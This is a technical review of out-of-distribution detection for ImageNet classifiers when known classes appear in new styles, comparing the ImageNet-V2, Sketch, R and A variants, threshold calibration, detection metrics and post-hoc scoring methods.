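# Out-of-distribution detection when the known classes themselves shift: tests on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A

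## What a detector should do when familiar objects look different

An image classifier gives each image one label from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an image shows something that is not on the list. Researchers most often test detection on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Suppose a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K receives a photograph of a golden retriever, a pencil sketch of a golden retriever, and a photograph of a capacitor. Golden retriever is one of the 1,000 classes, but capacitor is not. The classifier must still choose one of its labels for the capacitor, and it may give that label a high probability.

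A detector works alongside the classifier and accepts or rejects each image. It gives the image a score and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold. A higher score means that the image more likely belongs to a known class. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. The classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit; the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the detector takes the largest probability. The energy score is instead the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. Both scores are post-hoc, meaning that they need only a trained classifier and no retraining.

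An image is in-distribution (ID) if its true class is on the classifier's list and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is not. The sketched retriever is therefore ID, even though it looks unlike the training photographs. Two kinds of shift separate the three images. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines semantic shift as a change that leaves no overlap between the test and training classes, as with the capacitor. Under covariate shift, as with the sketch, the distribution of the images, P(x), changes, but the relation between an image and its label, P(y|x), does not. Four variants of ImageNet contain known classes under covariate shift: ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-Sketch (sketches), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs that a standard classifier got wrong).

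The literature uses "OOD" both for known classes that look different and for unknown classes, so readers have to check which one the term refers to. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, pools images of 314 ImageNet classes from all four variants and labels them "closed-set OOD data", although their classes are known. It keeps "open-set OOD" for the remaining 686 ImageNet classes, which serve as the unknown classes.

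### Reject the sketch, leave it out, or accept it

Everyone agrees that a detector should accept the photographed retriever and reject the capacitor. The literature has treated the sketch in three ways.

The first option is to count a familiar object that looks different as OOD. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) asked how a model can avoid predicting when the class is new, and how it can reject a low-confidence prediction when the class is familiar but the image is not. They granted that a model generally cannot tell these two situations apart, and proposed handling both with a single estimate of whether the image comes from the training distribution. A sketch of a familiar object does not come from that distribution, so by their standard a good detector flags it.

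Hsu and colleagues tested detectors on DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 classes in several styles. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes and set the threshold to accept 95% of held-out photographs of those classes. Their strongest detector rejected 37.5% of the sketches of known classes and 83.1% of the images of known classes in the quickdraw style, but only 14.0% of the photographs of the other 172 classes. They concluded that semantic shift (new classes) is hardest to detect when it occurs without a change in style, which is a fair reading of their numbers. But the 83.1% is a success only if the quickdraw images count as out-of-distribution. If they count as in-distribution, it is an error rate, and the detector rejects most known objects in that style while accepting 86% of the photographs of unknown classes.

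A second group of papers leaves shifted images of known classes out of the test. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes detecting semantic shift as the mainstream of the field and says that most classifiers are expected to cope with covariate shift by themselves. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, likewise observe that the conventional set-up assumes no covariate shift at test time. This keeps the experiment simple, but it means that a detector can top a benchmark without being tested on whether it accepts shifted images of known classes, such as a sketch of a dog.

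The third treatment counts the sketch as ID and includes it in the test. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed this treatment, and its name, in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arguing that rejecting shifted images contradicts a primary goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. One of their three benchmarks shows why this matters in practice. The training images are chest X-rays from one Spanish regional image bank, and the task is to identify COVID-19. The shifted ID images are X-rays of COVID-19 patients from two other sources, and the unknown classes include X-rays of hands taken to assess bone age. A detector fails at this task if it rejects a chest X-ray because another hospital's machine took it, even if it also rejects every X-ray of a hand.

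*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, adopted full-spectrum detection for ImageNet for two reasons. First, a person sorting dogs from cars would not mark a blurry dog as novel. Second, users normally discard the classifier's answer when the detector flags an image, so a detector that flags shifted images cancels whatever robustness the classifier has. On the suite's ImageNet benchmark, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC (defined below) when shifted images were counted as ID. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports results on the full-spectrum test, for both the full ImageNet and a 200-class subset.

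*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts make the classification task ill-posed even though the list of classes has not changed, and that a system should then discard the prediction as unreliable. That seems right for a photograph too dark for anyone to name the dog's breed, but it is much less convincing for a clean sketch of a retriever, which a person recognises at once. People disagree about rejection partly because they have different images in mind, and the paper's argument does not support rejecting every unfamiliar style.

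A fourth target is failure detection, in which the detector should accept the images that the classifier labels correctly and reject all others, whatever their class or style. Whether the detector should accept the sketched retriever then depends on whether the classifier in use labels that image correctly.

### AUROC, FPR95 and a worked example

Published results mostly use two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

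An artificial example shows how the two behave under covariate shift. The scores of each group of images follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean score is 2 for clean ID images (the photographed retriever), 1 for shifted ID images (the sketch) and 0 for OOD images (the capacitor), so the shift halves the gap between the mean scores of ID and OOD images.

In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold that accepts 95% of clean ID images is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355. An OOD image passes if its score is at least 0.355 above the OOD mean, so the FPR95 on clean images is 36%.

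For the sketches, the same threshold lies 0.645 below the mean score, so 74% of them pass. The detector therefore rejects 26% of these known objects, while its designer planned on 5%.

Alternatively, the threshold can be reset to accept 95% of the sketches. It then drops to 1 − 1.645 = −0.645 and wrongly accepts 74% of OOD images. This matches the share of sketches that the fixed threshold correctly accepts, because each threshold lies 0.645 below the mean of the group in question.

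AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. With clean images, the difference between the two scores has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 92%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With shifted images, the mean difference is 1 and the AUROC is Φ(1/√2), or 76%.

A full-spectrum test mixes the clean and shifted images and uses one threshold that accepts 95% of the mixture. If the two groups are equally large, the threshold is about −0.34 and the AUROC is 84%.

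| Images used to set the threshold | Threshold | Clean ID accepted | Shifted ID accepted | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ID | 0.355 | 95% | 74% | 36% |
| Equal mixture of clean and shifted ID | −0.34 | 99% | 91% | 63% |
| Shifted ID | −0.645 | over 99% | 95% | 74% |

When papers report an FPR95 for ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, they normally use the last row, where the threshold is set on the shifted set itself. This is a valid measure of how well the detector separates sketches of known objects from unknown objects. It does not show how many known objects a detector calibrated on standard ImageNet would reject, and readers can't calculate that from the published figures. If the mean score of clean ID images in the example rises from 2 to 3 and the other two groups stay the same, the AUROC on the shifted set stays at 76% and its FPR95 at 74%, because neither calculation uses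 clean images. But the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images rises to 1.355, so a detector using it accepts only 36% of the sketches instead of 74%.

Papers also define FPR95 in different ways. In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the "positive" class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. In the example this threshold is 1.645, and it flags 36% of clean and 74% of shifted ID images. These figures match those of the other convention only because all three groups have the same spread. Under the OpenOOD convention, adding shifted ID images to the test does not move the threshold, because it depends only on OOD scores. But a working system's threshold has to be set without knowing what OOD images will arrive. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) calibrate their detector on ID validation images alone,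 since OOD samples are commonly unavailable in deployment. They state the assumption that the calibration images represent the ID images met in deployment, which covariate shift violates.

### Acceptance rates when the threshold stays fixed

Few papers set a detector's threshold on standard ImageNet and then report how it treats shifted images of known classes. The supplement to Averly and Chao's *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) has the most complete figures for the four variants. They set a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of the ImageNet validation images, then recorded how many images of each variant passed the same threshold. Their six classifiers were three ResNets (convolutional networks) of increasing depth, a ResNet-50 trained for robustness, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and a CLIP model. CLIP learns from pairs of images and texts and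 classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. For ImageNet-V2, they used one of its easier versions.

| Classifier | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 68.9% | 84.5% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 93.7% | 66.5% | 70.4% | 75.3% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 93.4% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 74.9% |
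| ViT-B/16 | 94.2% | 60.1% | 54.2% | 60.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 95.4% | 78.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |

*Share of known-class images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of standard ImageNet.*

Acceptance stays within two percentage points of 95% on ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs of the same kind, but falls much further when the style changes. With a ResNet-50, the detector rejects 34% of ImageNet-Sketch and 28% of ImageNet-R, although its threshold was set to reject 5%. A better classifier does not by itself make the detector more tolerant of new styles. Among the five classifiers other than CLIP, higher accuracy on the shifted images tends to go with lower acceptance. For example, ViT-B/16 classifies more of ImageNet-R correctly than the ResNets do (44%, compared with 36% for ResNet-50), but its detector rejects almost half of the set.

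At the same threshold, the detector also accepted many unknown objects. Averly and Chao report that, with the ResNet-50, it accepted 71.6% of images from Places, a set of scene photographs whose classes lie outside ImageNet. This is the same as its rate for ImageNet-R. It was more likely to accept near-OOD photographs, which show unknown classes chosen for their closeness to the known ones, than sketches of known objects (84.5% compared with 65.7%).

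CLIP's unusually high acceptance rate on ImageNet-R, 92.3%, comes with a higher acceptance rate for unknown classes. Its detector accepted 91.9% of the near-OOD set and 62.7% of unknown plants and animals from iNaturalist, where the ResNet-50 accepted 52.8%. This CLIP model classifies only 59.8% of standard ImageNet correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ResNet-50. A threshold that must accept 95% of a test set has to be low if the model is often unsure on that set, which probably explains part of CLIP's high acceptance rates.

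The results depend more on the choice of score than on the choice of classifier. In a second set of measurements, Averly and Chao compared five scores, this time with a threshold that accepted 95% of the *correctly classified* ImageNet images. This threshold is stricter, accepting about 87% of all ImageNet images with the maximum softmax probability and a ResNet-50. The five scores were the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, the largest logit, ViM and GradNorm. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the image's internal features are from those typical of the training data, and GradNorm uses the size of a gradient at the last layer of the network.

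| Score (ResNet-50) | Correctly classified ImageNet-R accepted | All ImageNet-R accepted | Unknown scenes (Places) accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.8% | 53% | 48.8% |
| Largest logit | 51.0% | 22% | 46.2% |
| Energy | 46.4% | 19% | 48.9% |
| ViM | 47.5% | 20% | 72.4% |
| GradNorm | 86.0% | 72% | 44.8% |

*The column for all of ImageNet-R combines the published rates for correctly and wrongly classified images, weighted by the classifier's 36.2% accuracy on that set.*

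The energy score rejected more than half of the renditions that the classifier had labeled correctly. Across all of ImageNet-R, it accepted about one in five known objects, yet it also accepted nearly half of the unknown scenes. ViM accepted even more of the scenes. On ImageNet-V2, all five scores accepted about 94% of the correctly classified images, so a test using only new photographs would have shown no difference between them. GradNorm performs best with this classifier, but the result does not carry over to others. It is useless as a detector for ViT-B/16, where, with a threshold set in the same way, it accepted between 93% and 99% of the images in every unknown-class set in the study.

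Ordinary drift between training and test images can also make a calibrated detector raise too many false alarms, though less severely. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that, across the settings it examined, a detector calibrated on its training images wrongly flagged ID images at 1.94 times the intended rate. With a target of 5%, that would be almost 10% of ID images.

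Unlike in the worked example, that near-doubling came from a change in the spread of the image features. Their averages had not moved meaningfully, and correcting for a shift in the mean recovered nothing. A wider spread of scores can have the same effect. If the clean ID images in the example kept their mean score of 2 but their standard deviation grew from 1 to 1.27, the old threshold would reject about 10% of them. Monitoring only the average score would not reveal this change.

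One direct comparison of a fixed and a reset threshold comes from the related problem of detecting adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) set a threshold on 5,000 clean test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, aiming to flag 5% of harmless images by mistake. On another 5,000 clean images, the rate was 5.58%. It stayed close to 5% under mild changes of brightness and contrast, but rose well above that under severe pixelation and noise. A new threshold chosen on images with the same alteration brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in all five conditions tested. In the worked example, however, the lower threshold also doubled the share of OOD images that got through.

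Resetting the threshold also requires a supply of known-class images in the new style, which *A Few Large Shifts* lists as a condition of deployment. A benchmark meets this condition automatically because its images come in folders labelled sketch or photograph. A system in use receives sketches and photographs in one stream, mixed with images of unknown objects such as capacitors, and would have to tell these apart before it could choose a threshold for each style. Methods that adjust the threshold during use have so far concentrated on semantic shift. *ASAT* (2025) updates both the score and the threshold using human labels and can guarantee a limit on false positives, provided the OOD images keep coming from the same distribution. It leaves covariate shift to future work.

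## How the four ImageNet variants were made

All four variants take their class names from ImageNet-1K, so researchers can test an ImageNet-1K classifier on any of them without retraining it. The variants differ in where the images came from and how their makers chose which to keep.

The original ImageNet is the reference point. Its makers gathered candidate images for each class from sites such as Flickr, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to pick out the images that showed the class. The workers were told to exclude paintings and drawings. The test set called "standard ImageNet" is the validation set, which has 50 photographs for each of the 1,000 classes.

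### ImageNet-V2: new photographs collected the same way

By 2019, researchers had compared classifiers on the same ImageNet validation images for almost ten years, and some of the reported progress could have come from tuning to those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019) tested this with ImageNet-V2, a new set of images. To make it, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 candidates for one class at a time. The workers selected the images that contained the class, whatever else was in the scene. At least ten workers judged each image.

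An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. An image that every worker selects usually shows the object clearly, while one that half of them don't select is confusing or may have the wrong label. Recht and colleagues mixed original validation images into the grids so they could measure selection frequencies for those too.

They then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, each with 10,000 images, ten per class. For the first, they matched the distribution of selection frequencies in each class of the original validation set. For the second, they took only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and for the third, the ten most often selected images of each class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on standard ImageNet for the first set, 3.2 points lower for the second and 2.1 points higher for the third. "ImageNet-V2" alone normally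 means the first, matched set. Averly and Chao used one of the easier sets, so their acceptance rates of close to 95% probably overstate how well a fixed threshold carries over to the matched set.

Individual classifiers lost between 11 and 14 points on the matched set. ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. These drops are too large to be chance, because a test on 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. Accuracy on the new images followed the line 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2, so each point gained on the old images brought slightly more than a point on the new ones. This does not fit the explanation that classifiers had been tuned to the old images, because the newest ones, which had the most opportunity for such tuning, would then have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that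 the classifiers generalized poorly to them.

They proposed a simple model of how this could happen. It assumes that image difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ). The classifier's accuracy on the whole set is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Raising μ lowers every classifier's accuracy but leaves their order unchanged, which is very nearly what happened.

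Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but more flips would reveal the difference.

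The Flickr candidates had not been filtered, while ImageNet's makers had already removed the less recognisable photographs. When eight of ten workers select a photograph, that count is therefore more likely to overestimate its true selection frequency by chance if the photograph is from Flickr than if it is from ImageNet. In the paper's illustrative model, selection frequencies in the candidate pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and n workers judge each image. A share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set then has ImageNet's selection frequencies, and the rest has those of the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the unfiltered part is 29%.

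Engstrom and colleagues tested the idea on the real images by having 40 workers judge every image in the matched set and a sample of the original one. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the first study had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

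In both papers, the new images are harder to recognise. The papers differ on how much accuracy classifiers lose on new photographs that are no harder than the old ones, but after the correction this loss is at most small. For detection, ImageNet-V2 is therefore mostly a test of slightly higher difficulty, with style and source held nearly constant. Its labels seem sound. Recht and colleagues reviewed the sets by hand and removed incorrect images, though they note that many ImageNet classes have no exact definition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people classified the old and new images about equally well.

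### ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R: drawings and other renditions

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch to test a training method that discourages classifiers from relying on small local patterns. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and started with 100 images per class. They then deleted by hand any images that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. The final dataset has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, the same as the standard validation set. The sketches keep the shape of the object but lose its colour and most of its texture.

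The total of 50,000 overstates the number of different drawings, because Wang and colleagues flipped and rotated images to fill any class that cleaning had left with fewer than 50. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues later reused the drawings in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) and found mirrored duplicates, completely black images and an incorrectly collected "pirate ship" class. The benchmark counts rejecting a black image as an error, even though it isn't really a mistake.

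AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly, compared with 56.5% of standard ImageNet in Recht and colleagues' tests. It made some errors with high confidence. It labelled a drawing of an Afghan hound as a mop, probably because of the long fur, and a drawing of red wine as a goblet, both with a maximum softmax probability of 0.74. The second error is partly a flaw in the label, since the drawing also shows part of a goblet.

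ImageNet-R (R for renditions) covers a wider range of styles. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected 30,000 images of 200 classes, including cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. They searched mainly on Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers selected the correct results, and graduate students then removed images with wrong or multiple labels.

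The 200 classes in ImageNet-R were chosen partly by how easy it was to find renditions of them, which are more common for strawberries than for radiators. The selection was also meant to spare annotators from having to tell a painted Norwich terrier from a painted Norfolk terrier. Choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among ImageNet's full 1,000, so accuracy on ImageNet-R should be compared only with accuracy on standard photographs of the same 200 classes. A ResNet-50 classified 92.1% of those photographs correctly but only 36.1% of the renditions.

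ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are not independent tests, because ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, with the flawed images removed. A detector that rejects line drawings therefore does poorly on both. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R. This is true of style, since a sketch is one kind of rendition, but ImageNet-Sketch covers five times as many classes as ImageNet-R.

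### ImageNet-A: photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for unaltered photographs for ImageNet-A that people can classify but classifiers cannot. For each of 200 classes, they downloaded photographs from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where users identify plants and animals. They ran these through two ResNet-50s and discarded a photograph if the networks classified any of ten crops of it correctly, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.

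Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others, so the next step limited each one to 15 photographs. The researchers then picked clear images of a single class by hand, which left 7,500 photographs. In the dragonfly class, for example, 8,925 of 81,413 photographs passed the networks' filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and the researchers kept 80.

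A newly trained ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering classified 2.2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on standard photographs of the same classes, and Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues estimate that their graduate students reached about 90% on ImageNet-A. Many of the errors come from the background or colour and texture. For example, networks associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In frames of one swimming alligator, the predicted class switched between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

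The 2.2% accuracy does not measure how well a ResNet-50 does on photographs from these websites, because the filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs before anyone measured accuracy. The difficulty also depends on which network did the filtering. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 classifiers and found that those less accurate than the ResNet-50 on standard ImageNet stay close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level accuracy on ImageNet-A climbs steeply.

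ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each have 200 classes but share only 86, including golden retriever, jellyfish and school bus. ImageNet-R has 31 dog breeds and ImageNet-A has five, while ImageNet-A has more household objects, such as doormats and toasters. The appendix of *Natural Adversarial Examples* prints two lists of classes under its heading for ImageNet-A. The first appears to be ImageNet-R's list, since it contains snow leopard, a class that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues say they avoided. Together the two lists cover 200 + 200 − 86 = 314 classes, the number that *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats as known when it pools the four variants.

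Because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A share only some of their classes, a difference between results on the two can come from the classes as well as from the kind of shift. The choice of classes can also change which images count as ID. Dalmatian is one of ImageNet-R's 200 classes but is not in ImageNet-A, so a dalmatian image is ID only for a model whose outputs are limited to the ImageNet-R classes.

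ImageNet-C, a related test set, contains copies of the standard validation images altered by 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity.

### Classification accuracy, then and now

The table compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, as a historical baseline, with ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP. The CLIP model is zero-shot, meaning it was not trained on ImageNet's labels. The CLIP figures come from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and those in *Prompting without Panic* (Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues, 2025) agree to within 0.1 points.

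| Test set | Images | Classes | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 50,000 | 1,000 | 76.1% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | about 64% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | 12.0% (AlexNet) | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | 36.1% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | 2.2% | 47.9% |

*Share of images classified correctly. The ResNet-50 figure for ImageNet-V2 is an estimate from Recht and colleagues' fitted line. The figure for ImageNet-Sketch is for the older AlexNet, which Wang and colleagues used as their baseline.*

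CLIP is less accurate than the ResNet-50 on standard ImageNet but far more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R has fewer classes than standard ImageNet, so CLIP's 74.0% there does not show that renditions are easier for it to classify than photographs. Nor does it show that CLIP can classify images in styles absent from its training data, because that data came from the web and may include similar renditions. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues had the same difficulty with a network pre-trained on about a billion Instagram images. The pre-training raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.5% to 75.8%, but Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so they could not determine whether ImageNet-R was a shift for that network.

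Different training methods improve accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which supports treating them as tests of different weaknesses. When researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in artistic styles, its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 36.1% to 41.5%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by only 0.13 points. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images, added 1.1 points on ImageNet-R and 9.2 points on ImageNet-A.

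CLIP ViT-B/16 dates from 2021 and is small by current standards, so newer models can exceed its results. It is still commonly used for testing, and recent work has improved its results without replacing the model. Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 methods that adapt CLIP's predictions during testing, using only unlabelled images. The best results were 64.0% on ImageNet-V2, 52.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, 79.3% on ImageNet-R and 58.4% on ImageNet-A.

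### What each kind of selection should do to a detector's score

ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are each defined by a source or style of image that was chosen without using a classifier. Scores should fall only a little on ImageNet-V2, because its photographs are the same kind as ImageNet's and only slightly harder. They should fall across most of ImageNet-Sketch, because sketches lack the colour and texture that a network trained on photographs has learned to use. Scores should vary more on ImageNet-R, because a photograph of a toy is closer to the training images than a tattoo or a line drawing is.

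For CLIP, calibration figures show roughly how far the average maximum softmax probability falls. The expected calibration error is the average gap between this probability and the accuracy, taken over groups of images with similar maximum probabilities, so the average probability on a test set can differ from the accuracy by at most this error. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report an error of 2.1 points on standard ImageNet and 5.0 points on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's average therefore lies between 64% and 69% on the standard photographs and between 41% and 52% on the sketches, a fall of at least 12 points on images of known classes. On ImageNet-V2, where the error is 3.0 points, the average is at least 57%, so the fall is at most 12 points and may be very small.

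ImageNet-A's effect on a detector's score is harder to predict because the dataset's filter limits the probability of the correct class to 15% but not the probability of a wrong one. The model may assign the remaining 85% or more to a single wrong class, which gives a high score, or spread it over many classes, which gives a low one. With a ResNet-50, Averly and Chao's detector accepted more of ImageNet-A than of ImageNet-R, which suggests that confident errors are common.

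Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues compared sets of images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much their features differ. The distance from ImageNet-A to the standard validation set is about 50, while ImageNet's own validation and test sets are about 1 apart. A score based on how close an image's features are to the training data could therefore fall on ImageNet-A even when the top probability stays high.

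In failure detection, which images the detector should reject also depends on the classifier. A ResNet-50 mislabels almost every image in ImageNet-A, so its detector should reject nearly all of them, whereas CLIP labels almost half of them correctly.

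## Classifier-based detectors on a mixture of clean and shifted images

Full-spectrum tests combine clean and shifted images of known classes into one in-distribution (ID) set and measure how well a detector separates it from images of unknown classes. Most detectors tested this way are post-hoc scores computed from a classifier trained only on photographs. Some scores use the classifier's outputs and others use its internal activations, so a change of style can lower them for different reasons.

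### How each score works and how a new style can lower it

The second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 turns an image into 2,048 numbers, called activations (a₁, a₂, and so on). Each activation tends to be large when the image contains a particular pattern, such as fur or a curved edge. For each class k, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the activations, called the logit f_k. The softmax function then converts the logits into class probabilities p_k.

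| Score | Formula | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max p_k | Outputs |
| Maximum logit | max f_k | Outputs |
| Energy | log Σ exp(f_k) | Outputs |
| ReAct | Energy, after replacing each a_j with min(a_j, b) | Trimmed activations |
| ASH | Energy, after setting all but the largest a_j to zero and adjusting the rest | Trimmed activations |
| Mahalanobis | max over classes c of −(a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c) | Feature geometry |
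| Nearest neighbours | −(distance from a to its k-th nearest training image) | Feature geometry |
| ViM | Energy − α × (length of the part of a outside the main training directions) | Feature geometry |

*In the Mahalanobis score, μ_c is the average activation vector of class c in training and Σ is the covariance matrix that all classes share. The constants b and α come from training images.*

The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy, so this probability depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a dog the logits 10, 6 and 4. The maximum softmax probability is 98% and the energy is 10.02. If a sketch of the same dog lowers every logit by 3, the probability stays at 98% but the energy drops to 7.02. If the sketch instead halves every logit, the probability falls to 84% and the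 energy to 5.17. The classifier still predicts dog in both cases. Such drops in energy may explain why Averly and Chao's energy detector rejected far more of the renditions that the classifier labelled correctly than the maximum softmax probability did.

ReAct caps every activation at a value b, a percentile of the activations on training images, because unknown images often produce a few abnormally strong activations that raise the logits. The cap does not help a sketch whose activations are too weak. A sketched dog has no fur texture, so the activations for fur stay low, which keeps the dog logit low.

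ASH removes weak activations. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares several of its variants. ASH-B sets all remaining activations to their average value. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(Q/Q_p), where Q is the sum of all activations before removal and Q_p is the sum of those that remain. If the remaining activations make up half of the total for a photograph, the factor is e², or 7.4. If a sketch activates only a few units and the remaining activations make up 90% of the total, the factor is 3.0. The sketch then scores lower even if its strongest activations are as strong as the photograph's.

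The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average, relative to how much training images vary in each direction. Suppose the variance in one direction is 0.01 and a drawing moves the activations by 0.5 in that direction. That alone adds 0.5²/0.01 = 25 to the squared distance, while the same move in a direction with a variance of 1 adds 0.25. The drawing can therefore look extremely unusual even when its class is clear from the logits. The nearest-neighbour score has a similar weakness, because the training images include few or no drawings near it. A drawing can lower the ViM score through both the energy and the distance term.

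RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, subtracts a background score based on one distribution fitted to all classes together. If a new style moves an image away from every class by a similar amount, the subtraction cancels much of that shift.

### Yang and colleagues' benchmarks and the SEM score

Yang and colleagues, who introduced full-spectrum detection, argued that detectors meant to find semantic shift relied on covariate shift. Detectors could score well this way on older benchmarks because the unknown images usually came from another dataset and also looked different. To demonstrate this, they built a score from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly capture an image's style rather than its content. With the handwritten digits of MNIST as the known classes, this score reached an AUROC of at least 99.7% against each of six sets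 of unknown images. The maximum softmax probability reached 88.8% on one of these sets, the letters of notMNIST.

Their three benchmarks add known classes in other styles.

| Benchmark | Training images | Shifted ID images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | MNIST digits | House numbers (SVHN) and scanned digits (USPS) | notMNIST letters, clothing | Textures, objects, scenes |
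| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet images of the same ten classes, corrupted CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | Digits, clothing, textures, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
| COVID | Chest X-rays from one image bank | Chest X-rays from two other sources | Bone X-rays, CT scans | Digits, objects, textures |

Their own detector, SEM, tries to remove style from the score. It starts from the network's top-layer features x, which contain information about both the object and the style. The first-layer statistics x_n represent the style alone. If the object information x_s and the style are independent, the probabilities multiply: p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n). Rearranging gives the score:

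SEM = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

Yang and colleagues estimate each probability by reducing the features to at most 50 dimensions and fitting a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the training images. They use three components for the style and one per class for the top-layer features. Before doing this, they fine-tune the network for ten epochs to make the first-layer statistics of training images more compact and move those of artificially blended images away from them.

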